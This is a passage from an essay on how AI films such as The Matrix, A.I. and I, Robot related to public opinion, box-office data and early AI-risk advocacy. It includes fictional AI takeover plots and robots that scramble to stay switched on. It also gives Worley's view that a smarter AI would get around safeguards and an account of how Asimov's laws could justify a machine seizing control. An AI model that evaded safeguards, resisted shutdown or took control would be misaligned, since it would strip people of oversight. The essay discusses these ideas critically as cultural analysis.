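Other people came away wondering whether the world is real. The director Christopher Nolan remembered the film as a mainstream phenomenon that made people think, "Hey, what if this isn't real?" Philosophers had asked the same question for centuries. William Irwin, who edited a book of essays on the film, connected it with René Descartes's 1641 idea that an evil demon might be deceiving him about everything. Others have compared it to Plato's story of prisoners who mistake shadows on a cave wall for reality. The Wachowskis encouraged such comparisons with philosophy, and had the main actors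 read *Simulacra and Simulation* by the French philosopher Jean Baudrillard, who later said that the film was based on a misunderstanding of his ideas.

The red pill became a political phrase. In online men's rights groups, a man who has "taken the red pill" has come to believe that feminism oppresses men, and various far-right groups use the phrase for their own supposed hidden truths. They keep the film's idea that a hidden power deceives almost everyone, but replace the machines with whatever group they blame.

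The Wachowskis, who made *The Matrix*, both came out as transgender women years after its release. In 2020 Lilly Wachowski gave a very different reading of the film, saying they had intended it as an allegory of gender transition, at a time when "the corporate world wasn't ready". An early script had a character who was a man in the real world and a woman in the Matrix, which supports her account. She also said she did not know how far being transgender had been on her mind as they wrote. Reeves said nobody had mentioned the allegory to him when production started.

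The danger of AI was a small part of the response to *The Matrix*. The Los Angeles Times' report on the opening describes the film as a mixture of science fiction and martial arts and never mentions artificial intelligence. Race also connected the film with the internet boom rather than with fear of machines. Some writers took the machines literally. *Taking the Red Pill*, a 2003 essay collection, included pieces by technologists on whether the film's future was possible, but also essays on Buddhism, Christianity and economics.

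The film may be partly responsible for this. Morpheus explains the whole war in one short speech and admits that nobody knows which side struck first. The audience never learns what the machines wanted or how people lost control of them. The machines' reason for keeping humans alive also makes little sense, because a human body needs more energy in food than it gives back as heat. Machines like these are easy to treat as a metaphor, since little in the story depends on their being AI rather than demons or aliens.

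Reviews and essays are a poor guide to what ordinary viewers thought. Someone who went to a film for the fight scenes could still have gone home uneasy about computers and never written about it.

### Other films about AI

A wider comparison needs to allow for rising prices. The average American cinema ticket cost $4.21 in 1991, while The Numbers' *2026 Top-Grossing Movies (Inflation-Adjusted Dollars)* uses an average of about $11.96, nearly three times as much. The last column of the table roughly estimates how many tickets each film sold in North America by dividing its takings there by the average ticket price around the time of its release.

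The older films in the table are ones people often bring up when they argue about AI. The newer ones are some of the main AI films released in cinemas in 2025 and 2026.

| Film | The AI in it | North American takings | Tickets, roughly |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Terminator 2* (1991) | A military computer starts a nuclear war, and a reprogrammed killer robot protects a boy | $205 million | 49 million |
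| *The Matrix* (1999) | Machines imprison humanity in a simulation | $171 million | 34 million |
| *A.I.* (2001) | A robot child loves his human mother | $79 million | 14 million |
| *I, Robot* (2004) | A central computer seizes power to protect people from themselves | $145 million | 23 million |
| *Her* (2013) | A man and his computer's operating system fall in love | $26 million | 3 million |
| *Ex Machina* (2015) | A robot manipulates the man who is testing her so that she can escape | $25 million | 3 million |
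| *M3GAN* (2023) | A robot doll kills to protect a girl | $95 million | 9 million |
| *Mission: Impossible – The Final Reckoning* (2025) | A rogue AI tries to take control of the world's nuclear weapons | $197 million | 17 million |
| *M3GAN 2.0* (2025) | The doll fights a rogue military robot | $24 million | 2 million |
| *Tron: Ares* (2025) | A military program enters the physical world and disobeys its maker | $73 million | 6 million |
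| *Mercy* (2026) | An AI judge tries a detective for murder | $24 million | 2 million |
| *Good Luck, Have Fun, Don't Die* (2026) | A man from the future recruits strangers in a diner to stop a rogue AI | $8 million | 0.7 million |
| *The AI Doc* (2026) | A documentary about the dangers and promise of real AI | $1.3 million | 0.1 million |

*Terminator 2*, *The Matrix* and *I, Robot* sold the most tickets of the films compared here, but this may not mean that audiences prefer dangerous machines to friendly ones. All three are expensive action films with stars, while *Her* and *Ex Machina* were much cheaper dramas that opened in a handful of cinemas. *Good Luck, Have Fun, Don't Die* also has an AI that threatens the world, and it sold about one-seventieth as many tickets as *Terminator 2*.

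Audience grades do not follow the type of AI either. *Terminator 2* got an A+ from CinemaScore, *I, Robot* and the *Mission: Impossible* film each got an A−, and *M3GAN* got a B. *M3GAN 2.0* and *Tron: Ares* each got a B+, better than the original *M3GAN*, but ticket sales for both were well below what their studios had expected.

*M3GAN* and its sequel are the closest thing in the table to a controlled comparison, because they share a doll, director and lead actress. The first came out in January 2023, a few weeks after ChatGPT, and the second in June 2025, when AI was far more familiar. The sequel took about a quarter as much, although it should have benefited if curiosity about AI sold tickets. The producer, Jason Blum, thought the mistake had been to change too much at once. The first film was a horror comedy released in January, a quiet month, while the second was closer to an action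 film and had to compete in the summer. Because genre and release date both changed, and the novelty had also worn off, even this comparison cannot isolate the effect of curiosity about AI.

The rest of the table is even harder to interpret, because thirteen films are too few to separate the effect of the subject from those of the stars, genre, budget, release date, number of cinemas and existing fans. People in North America also now buy roughly half as many cinema tickets a year as in 1999, so 17 million tickets in 2025 was a bigger share of the market than it would have been then.

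The choice of films also affects how commercially successful AI appears as a subject. *Avengers: Age of Ultron* (2015), in which an AI tries to exterminate humanity, took $459 million, so adding it would make AI look very successful, although most of its audience presumably went for the Avengers. Adding *Transcendence* (2014), in which Johnny Depp's character uploads his mind and becomes a superhuman AI, would have the opposite effect, since it took $23 million.

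A studio could measure interest in AI more directly by describing a planned film to two random groups of people, with an AI villain for one group and a human terrorist for the other. The star and the rest of the plot would be the same, so any difference in how many people wanted to see the film would come from the villain. The test would still measure only what people say they would watch, but it would remove most of the problems with the table.

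### The AI films of 2026

A film can top the box office and still do poorly, as *Mercy* did in January 2026. Chris Pratt plays a detective who has 90 minutes to persuade an AI judge that he did not murder his wife. The film opened in first place in North America, ahead of *Avatar: Fire and Ash*. The Numbers' *Mercy (2026)* puts its opening weekend at $10.8 million and its total North American gross at 2.3 times that. It grossed $53.7 million worldwide, less than its production budget of $60 million.

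Forecasters had expected *Mercy* to open at about $12 million, but a winter storm hit more than half of the American population that weekend, according to The Daily Beast's *‘Avatar’ Kicked Off Box Office Top Spot by AI Thriller*. The storm probably kept some people at home, so the shortfall is very weak evidence of how audiences feel about AI judges. Fortune's *Lord of the Rings cracks top 10 in wintry box office weekend* (2026) reports that takings for the horror film *28 Years Later: The Bone Temple* fell by 71% on the same weekend despite good reviews. The weather explains *Mercy*'s low multiple (its total gross divided by its opening weekend) less easily, because a bad first weekend should raise the multiple if people who stayed in because of the snow go later.

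The documentary *The AI Doc: Or How I Became an Apocaloptimist* was the film that dealt most directly with advanced AI risk. Its director, Daniel Roher, was about to become a father, and he asked leading figures in AI what kind of world his child would inherit. According to The Numbers' *The AI Doc*, it opened in 786 cinemas in March and took $646,020, or $822 per cinema. That is about 70 tickets per cinema over three days. Takings fell by 61% on the second weekend, and the two-week total was $1.27 million, or a little over 100,000 tickets.

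Comparing the documentary's ticket sales with those of films about fictional machines destroying the world is an unfair test of public interest in real AI risk. Few documentaries sell many tickets whatever their subject, and this one was available to watch at home within three weeks. A fair test would compare it with other current-affairs documentaries that had a similar release. Even so, the figures would have discouraged anyone who hoped a cinema documentary would bring the case for AI risk to a mass audience.

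*Artificial*, Luca Guadagnino's comedy about OpenAI, will open in the United States on Christmas Day 2026 and in Britain on 22 January 2027. Hibbs (2026), in *OpenAI CEO biopic Artificial from Luca Guadagnino confirms release date*, reports these dates and says that the distributor Neon took the film on after Prime Video dropped it. The A.V. Club's *Artificial doesn’t pull punches in its scathingly comic look at OpenAI’s origins* (2026) gives it a B and compares Andrew Garfield's Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, to a manipulative Bond villain. A comedy about the people who run an AI company can attract viewers who enjoy watching powerful people behave badly and have no particular view on AI, so the film's success would not by itself support the reverse of Race's inference.

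### How many people have seen these films

Even a hit film reaches only a minority of the public in cinemas. *The Matrix* sold 34 million tickets in the United States and Canada, about one for every nine people, and some fans went more than once. *A.I.* sold fewer than one ticket for every twenty people. Many more people watched at home. *The Matrix* was one of the first two DVDs to sell a million copies in the United States, and worldwide sales had passed 30 million by November 2003.

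In CBS News' *60 Minutes/Vanity Fair poll* (2016), a random sample of 1,021 American adults were asked by telephone to choose the best film about artificial intelligence from a list. *I, Robot* came first with 27%, followed by *The Terminator* with 18% and *A.I.* with 9%. *RoboCop*, *Blade Runner*, *Ex Machina* and *Metropolis* got smaller shares, and about one in five respondents had seen none of the films.

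*Exciting, Useful, Worrying, Futuristic* (Kelley, Yang and colleagues, 2021), a survey of public attitudes in eight countries, cites the CBS poll as evidence of how familiar AI films are. It reports that 19% had seen none of the listed films. Up to four in five American adults had therefore seen at least one, though the exact number is uncertain because some people gave no clear answer. The poll does not show how many had seen any particular film, since each person could name only one favourite. *The Matrix* does not appear among the results, and including it could only have lowered the share who had seen none of the films.

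Morning Consult's *National Tracking Poll #2304029* (2023) asked 2,201 American adults online for their opinions of 25 films about AI. *A.I.* did surprisingly well for a film that had disappointed in cinemas. About 35% had a favourable opinion of it, 12% had an unfavourable one, and 53% had no opinion or did not know. For *M3GAN*, which had been a hit three months earlier, 28% had a favourable opinion and 60% had no opinion.

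These numbers are far higher than one would expect from ticket sales. *M3GAN* sold about one ticket for every forty people in North America, yet 40% of the sample had an opinion of it. Some had streamed it, and others had perhaps seen only the trailer. The result for *A.I.* may also be too high. In April 2023, with ChatGPT constantly in the news, a hurried respondent could have read the title and rated the technology instead of the film.

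Among people aged 18 to 34, 38% had no opinion of *M3GAN*, compared with 84% of those aged 65 and over. A film that most young people know can therefore be almost unknown to older people, which matters if older people are more likely to vote.

People who have seen a film about AI may not think of it when AI comes up. In 2019, Kelley and colleagues asked 10,005 people what feelings or emotions the phrase "artificial intelligence" brought to mind, and let them answer in their own words. The researchers grouped answers that named Skynet (the military computer in the *Terminator* films), the Terminator or other films and characters with words such as "advanced" and "automation", and called the group "futuristic". Only 19% of Americans gave an answer in that group, so fewer than one in five named a film. But the question asked about feelings, and someone who answered "scary" may have been thinking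 of a film. Kelley and colleagues also cite a survey in which 58% of respondents said they got information about AI from films, television and social media, but that figure combines all three sources.

Most people in the CBS poll had probably seen at least one film on its list, and in several of those films machines turn on people. But when CBS News asked about the quest to advance AI, 53% called it important and only 15% called it dangerous. The poll was partly a joke (another option was that AI would make God angry), and people could not choose both "important" and "dangerous". Still, it suggests that millions of Americans had seen such films without concluding that real AI research was mainly a threat.

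Ticket sales are a reasonable measure of the attention a film received, though they leave out people who only watched it outside the cinema. *The Matrix*, a story about AI enslaving humanity, drew a very large cinema audience in 1999, so its subject did not put people off. Its ticket sales do not indicate whether viewers thought such a thing could happen, because they include both people who left worried about intelligent machines and people who just enjoyed the fight scenes.

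## How AI researchers and early risk advocates read the films

Some AI researchers and people who already expected AI to transform or endanger the world saw *A.I.* in 2001 and wrote in detail about its machines. Several also had opinions about how the film would affect public attitudes.

Researchers even helped to promote the film. On 30 April 2001, two months before its release, the AI laboratory at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology held a media event with the film-makers. MIT News' *MIT hosts event linked to artificial intelligence movie* (2001) reports that about 150 reporters came. Cynthia Breazeal, who had led the creation of the lab's social robot, Kismet, described the state of the art. The inventor Ray Kurzweil talked about when to expect further advances, Sherry Turkle about people's relationships with machines, and Rodney Brooks, the lab's director, about acceptance and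 ethics. The reporters also questioned the film's star, Haley Joel Osment, and its producer, Kathleen Kennedy, before touring the lab. Reuters' *USA* (2001), a catalogue entry for footage of the visit, quotes Kennedy as "quite astounded by some of the parallels" with things the film-makers thought they were making up. The studio wanted publicity and the lab presumably did too, so the event is weak evidence that anyone there found the film realistic.

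Some researchers made forecasts as bold as the film's. Just after the release, Scientific American published an article, also called *A.I.*, that matched the film's characters with real scientists and robots. The roboticist Hans Moravec thought machines might rival human intelligence as soon as 2050, and Marvin Minsky, a founder of the field, said that robots would inherit the earth but would be our children. The real robots were much less impressive than the film's. The closest match the magazine found for David's talking teddy bear was Sony's Aibo, a plastic robot dog that could chase a ball.

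Hal Finney hoped the film would win people over. On 9 June he told the Extropians mailing list that Sara Maitland, one of the writers who had worked with Kubrick, recalled him believing that intelligent computers "are our future" and intending the film "to make us love them".

### What they made of the machines

Kurzweil (2001), in *Spielberg catches Kubrick's baton*, was delighted by an advance screening and judged the androids to be "well-grounded science futurism". He expected scientists to finish reverse-engineering the human brain within thirty years and then to build machines with the same range of intelligence, some of them in human-looking bodies. He quibbled only about details. For example, he thought people would no longer need flat screens or paper books, because devices would write images directly onto the retina.

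Kurzweil also liked the way the machines behave. They are neither evil nor particularly destructive, and he thought the film's real threat was that machines might amplify the worst of human nature. He had long maintained that future AIs would revere their biological ancestors, and he wrote that this view "is supported in Spielberg's conception" of the robots in the last scenes. But Spielberg could have made those robots behave however he liked, so their behavior is not evidence of how real machines would act.

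Ben Goertzel, an AI researcher trying to build a thinking program, went to the cinema hoping for good publicity but left with "a rather sick feeling" in his stomach. In *AI, Hollywood Style*, Goertzel (2001) explained that the two classics about AI, *2001: A Space Odyssey* and *Blade Runner*, had already given the public a murderous computer and some dangerous androids. "Why not a warm, cuddly AI, finally?" he asked, since he thought real AIs were at least as likely to be friendly as menacing.

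Goertzel mostly objected to the film-making in *A.I.*, since its robot, David, is about as warm and cuddly as a robot could be. Nothing in his review suggests he feared the film would turn people against his work. He wanted the story to stop when David finds rows of copies of himself and throws himself into the sea, and he called the scenes after that a desperate attempt to tack on a happy ending. He still wanted someone to make a film as powerful as *2001* that came out "on the side of the angels".

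Eliezer Yudkowsky, a research fellow at the Singularity Institute, a nonprofit founded the year before to create humane AI, considered the film from the perspective of risk. In *Spoiler Review of A.I.*, Yudkowsky (2001) predicted that most critics would call the robots more human than the humans, which he thought was badly wrong. He saw them as more humane but much less human, because their designers had copied a few pleasant behaviours and, in David's case, a few real emotions. David bursts into loud laughter, then stops as if someone had flipped a switch. When he finally reaches the statue of the Blue Fairy and it shatters at his touch, he shows no despair. Yudkowsky praised whoever wrote that scene, because he thought a worse film would have had David break down.

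Yudkowsky mainly criticized the scientists in the story, who put what he called beta software in the body of a child, give it the emotions most likely to make people attached to it, and hand it to a mother already distressed about her own son. Nobody seems to have asked what would happen if she had to send it back. He thought the plot followed realistically from this one act of stupidity, and concluded that only people who understood the risks should deal with untested AIs.

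Yudkowsky and Goertzel disagreed about the swimming-pool scene. Some boys threaten David, the robot, with a knife, and he grabs his human brother for protection. They fall into the water, and David holds on until his brother nearly drowns. Yudkowsky found this believable because David's fear is either fully on or fully off, hiding behind his brother is the only response he knows, and nobody had thought about what that response would do underwater. Goertzel's comment was "yeah, right", because engineers who could build such a body would surely have taught the robot that people drown. They differed over what skilled engineers are likely to overlook. That question matters a good deal for advanced AI risk, but a scriptwriter's choice could not settle it.

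Yudkowsky and Goertzel were both puzzled by the abandoned robots that search a dump for spare parts. Yudkowsky asked why machines without emotions would want to survive. A capable system might work out that staying switched on would serve its aims, but he treated these robots as chatbots in human form, too simple to reason that way. He thought their programmers could easily have prevented the behaviour. Goertzel said a robot might run from danger just because of its programming, and wondered whether the human survival instinct was so different.

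Another dispute was about whether a machine could think without feeling. Thomas Homer-Dixon, a Canadian political scientist, called the film's unemotional robots "simply impossible" in The Christian Science Monitor's *We Ignore Scientific Literacy at Our Peril*. He cited brain research suggesting that people need emotion to plan and be creative, and concluded that a robot without any could not act like a human. Goertzel had a similar objection. Kurzweil thought emotion was the most intelligent thing people do and that machines would master it last, which means machines could be capable before they had it. Chatbots now converse fluently and write working software, and people still argue about whether they feel anything.

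Stevan Harnad, a cognitive scientist at the University of Southampton, thought the film had avoided that question. In his review, *Spielberg's AI: Another Cuddly No-Brainer* (2001), he starts by asking what makes David a robot. He argues that it cannot be David's synthetic parts, because if doctors gradually replaced a sick friend's organs with synthetic ones, we would not say the friend had become a robot. It cannot be his programming either, because a human baby has no more choice about being able to feel than David does.

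Harnad concluded that if David really feels, as viewers are meant to accept, then mistreating him is racism, not merely something like it, and there is nothing left to puzzle over. He thought the film kept its audience vaguely unsure by showing metal under the robots' skin. In his view, a better film would have left viewers unsure whether David felt anything or only acted as if he did, and then made them notice that they have the same problem with other people. He would have called that film *TT*, for the Turing test, which a machine passes if people cannot tell its conversation from a person's. He reposted the review on his blog, Skywritings, as *Spielberg's AI* (2023), a year after ChatGPT came out.

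The arena scene comes close to Harnad's question, because the crowd that came to see robots destroyed turns on the ringmaster when David begs for his life. This saddened the economist Robin Hanson, who argued in *Movie Review* (2001) that the other robots could not do what they did without complex inner lives and a will to live, but the crowd cared only about the one that cried like a little boy. Yudkowsky thought the crowd was right only by coincidence, since as far as it could tell, David could have been a more advanced chatbot. If Hanson and Yudkowsky were right about how people judge machines, a film can make its audience care about a robot with a child's face without teaching them how to tell which machines deserve concern.

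Hanson also criticized the story for focusing on how a few individuals treat each other and giving little sense of how AI would change the economy or society. He thought pretty much all AI stories got this wrong, and the criticism applies to most of the films in the previous section. Someone who learned about AI only from films might expect a robot in the family home but never think about what happens to wages or who ends up in charge.

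### Using films to reach the public

Gordon Worley's review, *Analysis of Spielberg's move, AI*, tried to turn interest in the film into interest in AI risk. Worley argued that trying to control an AI by forcing it to love people would fail, because a machine much smarter than its makers would get around any safeguard. He instead recommended Friendly AI, Yudkowsky's term for AI that wants good things for people in the first place. He linked to an introduction and begged readers to click on it before telling him he knew nothing about AI.

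Bill Hibbard, a computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin–Madison, had a more ambitious plan for educating the public. In *Super-intelligent Machines*, Hibbard (2001) expected machines far more intelligent than people within about a hundred years. He wanted designers to give them unconditional love for all humans. Designers would first train simple machines to recognise happiness in faces and voices, then build more complex machines that find human happiness rewarding. He doubted that democracies would ban intelligent machines, because the prospect of wealth without work was too tempting. But he thought people would approve of regulation once they understood the issues, as they had with household chemicals and cars.

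Hibbard made public understanding a condition of safety. In the abstract of *Public Education and Control*, the eleventh chapter of his book, he writes that machines will promote the happiness of all humans only if the public "understands the issues and asserts control" over their design (Hibbard, 2002). The disappointing sales of *A.I.* did not prompt this argument, because the contents page of *Götterdämmerung*, a draft from 7 April 2001, already lists a chapter with the same title, almost three months before the film came out (Hibbard, 2001). The draft's next chapter, "Visions of Machine Intelligence", which became chapter 12 of the book, has headings for technologists such as Kurzweil and Moravec but none for a film.

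In his later work *The Ethics and Politics of Super-Intelligent Machines*, Hibbard (2005) wrote that science-fiction books and films had produced "the beginnings of public awareness". He wanted a broad movement, similar to the environmental movement, to build on it. He reasoned that in a democracy the popular will determines policy when the public cares about an issue, and that lobbyists usually determine it otherwise. He also thought there might be little time, because machines that could improve their own designs might become powerful before an informed public had agreed on any rules.

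Five years later, Hibbard was less pleased with the effect of films. *AI is a Threat Despite Calming Voices* (Hibbard, 2010) described a public caught between frightening films, such as *The Terminator* and *The Matrix*, and experts who responded by playing down the danger. In 2009, a panel of the main American association of AI researchers had suggested telling people about "the low likelihood of the radical outcomes". Kurzweil had written that AI would share our values "because it will be us".

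Hibbard agreed that most of the films were unrealistic and was willing to suppose that humans would stay in control, but he worried about which humans. Intelligent machines could put most people out of work or give a dictator an unbeatable army, and if the rich could buy bigger artificial brains, everyone else might never catch up. An expert could convince viewers who had learned to fear a robot uprising from *The Terminator* that none was coming, and they might still not have heard of these other risks.

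The Singularity Institute tried to use a particular film. *I, Robot* opened in the United States on 16 July 2004. The day before, Emerson (2004), in *Singularity Institute Announces "3 Laws Unsafe" Campaign*, launched a website about the rules that the robots in the film are supposed to follow. Isaac Asimov had published these rules in 1942:

1. A robot may not injure a human being or, by doing nothing, allow one to come to harm.
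2. A robot must obey human orders, unless they conflict with the first law.
3. A robot must protect its own existence, unless this conflicts with the first or second law.

Tyler Emerson, the institute's executive director, said many people took the laws seriously as a guide for real AI, and he thought them dangerous. Three years earlier, Hibbard had pointed out that any set of laws is ambiguous and needs interpreting, so he feared a "super-intelligent lawyer looking for loopholes". The film's plot shows another problem. If a robot may not let people come to harm through inaction, and people keep starting wars, a sufficiently literal machine could decide that the first law requires it to take over. The second law, which requires robots to obey orders, would not stop it, because the first law takes priority.

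*I, Robot* suited this purpose well because its plot already raised doubts about the laws, so the institute only had to explain them. Emerson called the release "a wonderful chance to engage more people". The site was to carry articles, a blog, a reading list, a free newsletter and weekly poll questions. The announcement was made before the film opened, so it cannot show how many viewers visited the site or whether any changed their minds.

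### The argument about fictional evidence

In 2007 Yudkowsky, of the Singularity Institute, argued in his essay *The Logical Fallacy of Generalization from Fictional Evidence* that films were a bad starting point for discussing AI. He wrote that when he brought up advanced AI, more than half the time people's first response was to mention the *Terminator* films, *The Matrix* or Asimov's robots.

Watching a hundred films in which machines rebel shows us what film-makers thought people would pay to see, but gives us no information about how often real machines would rebel. Similarly, someone who wants to know how often bridges collapse can look at real bridges, but a film about a collapse won't help, because the writer chose to make the bridge fall.

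Writers also choose less likely events because they make better stories. Yudkowsky quoted the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who had pointed out that nobody makes films in which humanity goes extinct without warning, because they would be no fun to watch. Heroes need time to fight back and an enemy they have some chance of beating. In *The Matrix*, the machines have a use for living people, so there are still humans left to rebel.

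Even a careful writer aiming for realism would struggle to predict the future, because a story has to commit to one version of events, while a forecaster can assign probabilities to several. Suppose a plot depends on ten independent details, each with an 80% chance of being right. The chance that all ten are right is 0.8¹⁰, or about 11%. Each added detail may make the film feel more convincing, but it also makes the whole story less likely.

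Yudkowsky argued that a story can distort people's thinking even when they know it is fiction. If a conversation about AI starts with *The Terminator*, the participants end up discussing whether machines will hate us and whether soldiers could beat them. They may decide that the film is wrong on both points but still consider only the possibilities it raised, and so never think about a system that has no feelings about people and never needs to fight.

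This argument about reasoning seems right as an account of how such conversations can go wrong, but it does not measure how often films have this effect. Yudkowsky's count of what people said to him comes from his memory of his own conversations. The argument also does not rule out learning from a film. His 2001 review drew a lesson from *A.I.* about releasing an untested product, and that lesson holds up without the film because engineers do fail to foresee how people will use what they build.

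The argument also applies to people who dismiss a danger because they have seen it in a film. A scriptwriter's use of an idea is not evidence for or against it happening. Hibbard suspected in 2005 that this kind of dismissal was part of why politicians were avoiding the subject of intelligent machines. American planners were projecting the finances of Social Security, the national pension system, 75 years ahead, and none of them mentioned machines that might do everyone's job. Politicians might "risk ridicule by raising a science fiction issue", he wrote, or they might not know about intelligent machines or believe in them. The second explanation does not require films to have had any influence.

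The best defence of starting with films is that people had little else to start from. Few people in 2005 had any experience of a machine that seemed to think, but someone who had seen *I, Robot* at least knew what it would mean for a computer to follow its instructions and still do something terrible. Hibbard's "beginnings of public awareness" and the institute's website both relied on that familiarity. Yudkowsky's objection is strongest when the conversation never moves beyond the film, and "3 Laws Unsafe" was meant to prevent that. The defence is weaker now that most people can start from a chatbot they have used.

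### What they believed about the public

In 2001, insiders disagreed about how audiences had taken *A.I.* Homer-Dixon thought people took it too seriously. A few months before he saw it, an energy lawyer at a talk he gave in Washington asked him whether people would soon be able to solve any problem by connecting their brains to computers, as Kurzweil predicted. Homer-Dixon was appalled that such an intelligent man did not see how far this was from existing technology. He concluded from the lawyer's question and the "generally uninformed reaction" to *A.I.* that most people could no longer tell what was scientifically plausible.

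Finney took almost the opposite view, telling the Extropians on 2 July that they were missing the point by judging the robots as robots. He wrote that no mainstream reviewer had drawn any lesson about living with intelligent machines, because most of them considered the prospect so remote that doing so would have been absurd. The reviewers took the film to be about how people treat each other. The next day he remembered Maitland's account of Kubrick and admitted that he had been wrong about the film's purpose. This correction did not affect his point about reviewers, because Kubrick's intentions could not show how audiences had understood the film.

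Neither Homer-Dixon nor Finney surveyed viewers. Homer-Dixon's main example was a lawyer who had not been talking about the film, and Finney relied on critics. The other reviewers had little more evidence. Goertzel reported that his sons, aged eleven and eight, thought the end was "really, really stupid", and Worley mentioned a friend who mistook the robots in the last scenes for aliens.

Homer-Dixon's judgement of what was plausible has also held up poorly. He wrote that computers were far from being able to understand a simple sentence and that AI had not "even left the starting gate". Language models now routinely understand simple sentences, so the audiences he thought gullible were closer to the truth about talking machines than he was. Expertise in a technology in 2001 did not guarantee a good forecast of it, and it gave even less insight into what film audiences thought.

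Other insiders worried about the image of science. Linda Hitchin, a management lecturer, told Times Higher Education when *A.I.* opened in Britain that such films could start a broad debate about the ethics of AI, but often wasted the chance by showing scientists as madmen. Worley thought *A.I.* would not harm the public's perception of AI and might even help by "gradually future shocking" people, or getting them used to the future in small doses. Both assumed that films shape what people think, though they disagreed about this one.

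Journalists also gave opposite accounts of how *A.I.* was received. According to Harnad's *Immediate future of AI* (2001), a reporter for *Smart Business Magazine* asked Harnad on 27 July 2001 for help with a story about AI research that played off the film's "popularity here in the States". Three days later, Tim Race blamed the film's poor sales on weariness with technology in his column.

The assumption that the public learns about AI from films persisted long after *A.I.* had left cinemas. In Carnegie Council's *Humans Need Not Apply* (2016), the entrepreneur Jerry Kaplan told an audience that most of them got their ideas about AI from films, then asked who had seen *Her* and *Ex Machina*. He might have been right, but he had not asked them where their ideas came from. Few Americans named a film when Kelley and colleagues asked what feelings AI brought to mind, but that does not refute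 Kaplan, since people can pick up an idea from a film and forget where they got it.

Advocates' testimony is more useful for learning what they did and why. For a 2016 article in *Perspectives on Politics*, Charli Carpenter interviewed leading campaigners against autonomous weapons and attended their events. By her account, science fiction both helped and hurt them. Journalists and diplomats remembered the phrase "killer robots", but comparisons with *The Terminator* could make a current weapons policy problem sound like a fantasy about the far future. Campaigners are the best source on why they chose the slogan, but Carpenter and Kevin Young used their survey experiment to test whether it worked on the public.

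## Surveys of how people think about the distant future

The researchers and advocates who wrote about *A.I.* in 2001 had firm opinions about the public but had not surveyed it. Pollsters and psychologists have since asked people directly about the distant future, usually with AI as one item among many. If the public really ignored the future, people would have little to say about it and would not mind much how it turned out, though someone who rarely thinks about the year 2060 might still expect it to be grim and care about it.

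### How often people think decades ahead

In 2017 the Institute for the Future, a California nonprofit, asked 2,818 American adults how often they imagined the future. Jane McGonigal, who ran the survey, reported the results in Slate's *Our Puny Human Brains Are Terrible at Thinking About the Future* (2017). It found that 32% never thought about things that might happen 30 years ahead, and another 21% thought about them less than once a year. In total, 53% rarely or never looked that far ahead, compared with 36% for ten years and 27% for five. But 17% thought about the world 30 years ahead at least once a week, which would be around 40 million American adults.

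McGonigal's breakdown shows that 17% of Americans never think about something that could happen in ten years and 19% do so less than once a year. *The American Future Gap*, the Institute for the Future's own summary, combines these groups and reports that 36% never do, which makes Americans look more short-sighted than they were.

Age explains part of the result. Among older people, 75% rarely or never thought 30 years ahead, often because they did not expect to be alive then. More surprisingly, people with children or grandchildren thought about the future no more often than anyone else. They probably still care what happens to their families in 30 years but don't picture it, just as most people buy home insurance but seldom imagine their house burning down.

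It is also unclear what respondents had in mind. The 30-year question was about something that might happen, according to McGonigal, but about people's own lives, according to the institute's summary. Someone who worries about the climate in 2050 but never imagines their own retirement could answer either way.

*Cognitive representations of the future* (Tonn, Hemrick and Conrad, 2006) reports similar results from an earlier web survey of 572 people in 24 countries. It concludes that people had rich and varied ideas about the future but thought about it less than futurists might hope. McGonigal is also a futurist and teaches a course on the subject, so she may expect people to think about the future more than most see a need to. Her figures are also nearly ten years old, and the AI boom may have changed how much people think about the future.

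### What people expected of computers

People who seldom think about the future can still answer questions about it. For *Life in 2050* (2010), the Pew Research Center, an American polling organisation, telephoned 1,546 adults in April 2010 and asked what they thought would happen by 2050. Of these, 81% expected computers that could hold a conversation "just like a human being", though only 28% were sure of it. Chatbots could do this in ordinary written conversation within about fifteen years. The survey asked only whether it would happen by 2050, so the answers do not show how many people expected it to take until the 2040s.

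The forecast of talking computers came true, but respondents agreed with so many forecasts that some were bound to be right. Among the people who answered the question about computers, 53% expected ordinary people to travel in space by 2050, 41% expected Jesus to return and 31% expected an asteroid to hit the Earth.

Pew Research Center surveyed 1,001 adults by telephone in February 2014 for *U.S. Views of Technology and the Future* (2014). In the survey, 51% thought that within 50 years computers would be as effective as people at creating "important works of art", such as novels and paintings, and 45% thought they would not. College graduates were more sceptical, with 59% doubting it.

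Pew's summary described this as a forecast of art "indistinguishable from that produced by humans", which is an easier test than the one in the question. AI systems now make pictures, songs and prose that many people cannot tell from human work, so the forecast has passed the easier test decades early. Whether computers have made any important art is still a matter of opinion.

These surveys suggest that Americans did not consider intelligent machines too far-fetched to think about. A large majority expected talking computers twelve years before ChatGPT. However, Pew did not ask whether such computers would be dangerous, and people can expect a talking computer but see it as just a useful improvement, like a better telephone.

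### Hopeful in general, gloomy in detail

The 2014 survey also asked whether technology would make people's lives mostly better or mostly worse over the long term. Fifty-nine percent said mostly better and 30% said mostly worse. The interviewers introduced the question by saying that some books and films show technology improving life and others show it causing harm. This mildly primed people by bringing fiction to mind before they answered. Mentioning both kinds of story should have kept the priming fairly balanced, but there is no way to tell from the answers what people would have said without it.

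People were much less optimistic about particular technologies. In the same survey, 65% thought it would be a change for the worse if lifelike robots became the main carers for old and sick people. Even among those who expected technology to improve life, only 33% liked the idea.

In the 2010 survey, 61% of Americans were optimistic about the future of the United States over the next 40 years, but 58% expected another world war in that time. Since these figures add up to 119%, at least about a fifth of Americans must have held both views. In Pew Research Center's *Public Sees an America in Decline on Many Fronts* (2019), 56% were at least somewhat optimistic about the country's future, but majorities expected that by 2050 it would have a weaker economy, a wider gap between rich and poor and a workforce threatened by automation.

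A pollster could therefore find the public hopeful or gloomy, depending on whether the question was about the future as a whole or about particular parts of it. Answers to the general question may mostly reflect temperament or patriotism.

Answers about 2050 also seem to depend a good deal on the present. When Pew asked about the next 50 years in May 1999, during the boom, 81% were optimistic for themselves and their families. In 2010, after the financial crisis, 64% were optimistic about the next 40 years. Politics had an even clearer effect on expectations about health care. The share of Democrats who thought it would become more affordable doubled from 35% to 70%, while the share of Republicans fell from 41% to 30%. A Democratic president had just signed a major health care law, and respondents seem to have judged the law rather than thought hard about 2050.

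This gives some support to Tim Race's idea that the end of a boom can make people more pessimistic about the future. The effect on attitudes toward technology could be smaller, though, and Pew's figures don't measure whether such pessimism would keep anyone away from a film.

### How likely people think extinction is

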